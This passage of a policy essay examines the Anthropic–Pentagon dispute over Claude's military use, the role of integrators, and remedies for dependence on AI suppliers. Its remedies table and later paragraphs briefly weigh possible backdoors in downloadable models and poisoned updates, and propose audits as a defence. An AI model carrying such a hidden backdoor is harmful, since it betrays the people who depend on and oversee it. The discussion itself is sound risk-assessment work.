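Amodei's claim about autonomous weapons is mainly about $p$. He said the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This warning deserves weight because a supplier loses sales by calling its own product unready, although Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. The Pentagon could have asked for the evidence and run its own trials. Anthropic cannot know how well its model would perform inside a weapon it has never seen, so those trials might have shown that Claude was good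 enough for one narrow task.

Anthropic objects to mass surveillance because it regards it as a violation of fundamental rights, so it would presumably object even if Claude never made a mistake. The company is entitled to refuse to sell its product for that purpose, but knowing how the model works gives it no special authority on what surveillance a country should permit. Elected officials, legislators and courts have to decide that.

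The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche had said in April that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Both statements concern authority, and a person can have the authority to make a decision without having good evidence for it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The judges suggested that these traits could justify the Pentagon's distrust, but they are also a reason to listen when the model's maker says it is not ready.

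Letting the company veto uses of its model during operations would be a poor safeguard. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in the moment for permission to exceed a limit. Whoever answered would know little about the mission and might answer too late. A better safeguard would be for the company to disclose known failures and untested uses beforehand, and for a named official to decide whether to override a warning and record the reason for doing so. If the company and the official disagreed about $p$, an independent evaluator could test the model on the task.

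This arrangement works only if suppliers can safely report their doubts. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Such a supplier has a reason to keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, which would leave the Pentagon with less evidence to justify relying on the model.

### The firms in between

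Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls the people who fit AI into existing systems integrators, and argues that others overlook them and blame failures on the design or the user. Integrators have to tell developers how officials will use a model and teach officials what its outputs mean. The paper illustrates the danger with cryptographic tools, which can be mathematically sound and still fail through careless use. Its example is the Japanese naval codes of 1942, in which repeated codewords for places helped American codebreakers discover that Japan planned to attack Midway.

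Poor communication through an integrator may have worsened the Anthropic dispute. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's legality. A direct channel for technical concerns would have made the executive's concern easier to identify.

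Integrators also determine how hard it is to replace a model. Müller and colleagues want them to maintain and update the system and to prepare for shutdowns. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members might have to re-engineer products for the government and did not know which rules applied when Claude had helped produce part of a product. Some contractors may drop Claude even when they could legally keep it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

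### Remedies and their costs

An organisation can reduce its dependence on a supplier in several ways, but each leaves some risk.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Losing one supplier | Events that remove all of them at once | Testing and training for every model |
| Bought models on government machines | Remote changes and sudden shutdown | Flaws already in the model | Hardware, staff and an ageing version |
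| Downloadable models | Withdrawal by the maker | Unknown training data and possible backdoors | Doing all the assurance work alone |
| Outside audits | False or incomplete claims by the maker | Disputes over permitted uses | Delay and access to secrets |

Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. The chance of losing both is 1 percent if the causes are independent, but about 5 percent if half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a failure at a cloud company that both use. Adding suppliers also lengthens testing. At 100 trials a day, a team that runs 300 trials on each of 20 tasks needs 60 days per model, or 480 days to test one model from each of the eight suppliers now cleared for the Pentagon's most secret networks.

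If a model runs on government machines, losing the supplier causes a gradual decline rather than a sudden stop, because staff can keep using the last version they tested. The evidence in Lin's court suggests that the Pentagon already had much of this protection. A contract could add the right to keep running that version for a fixed period after a dispute. This would address the fear of a sudden shutdown, but not the appeals court's point that the military will eventually need newer models.

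Once a model's maker has published its files, anyone can download and run it without the maker's continued cooperation. An organisation can check that nobody has altered the files since publication, but that check doesn't show what the publisher put in them. If the publisher is anonymous or based in a rival state, there may be nobody to hold accountable for a backdoor. Such a model might still be acceptable for low-stakes work on an isolated network. Building a model in house, as Taddeo and colleagues recommend, gives more control over its origin, but few agencies could afford to match the leading companies.

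Outside auditors could examine what tests of the finished model may miss, such as the training data, who can change the model, and whether the version delivered is the one the supplier evaluated. This would address the fear of a poisoned update more directly than a promise to allow all lawful uses, though it could not establish that the supplier will renew its contract. The auditors would need access to trade secrets and perhaps to classified tasks, and the supplier should not be able to choose lenient ones.

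All these remedies work better if staff can still do the job without the model. An organisation can measure $w$ by switching the model off during an exercise and counting what its analysts miss. If analysts who once found 18 percent of launchers unaided now find only 5 percent, the organisation has become more dependent on its supplier, even if the contract and the model have not changed.
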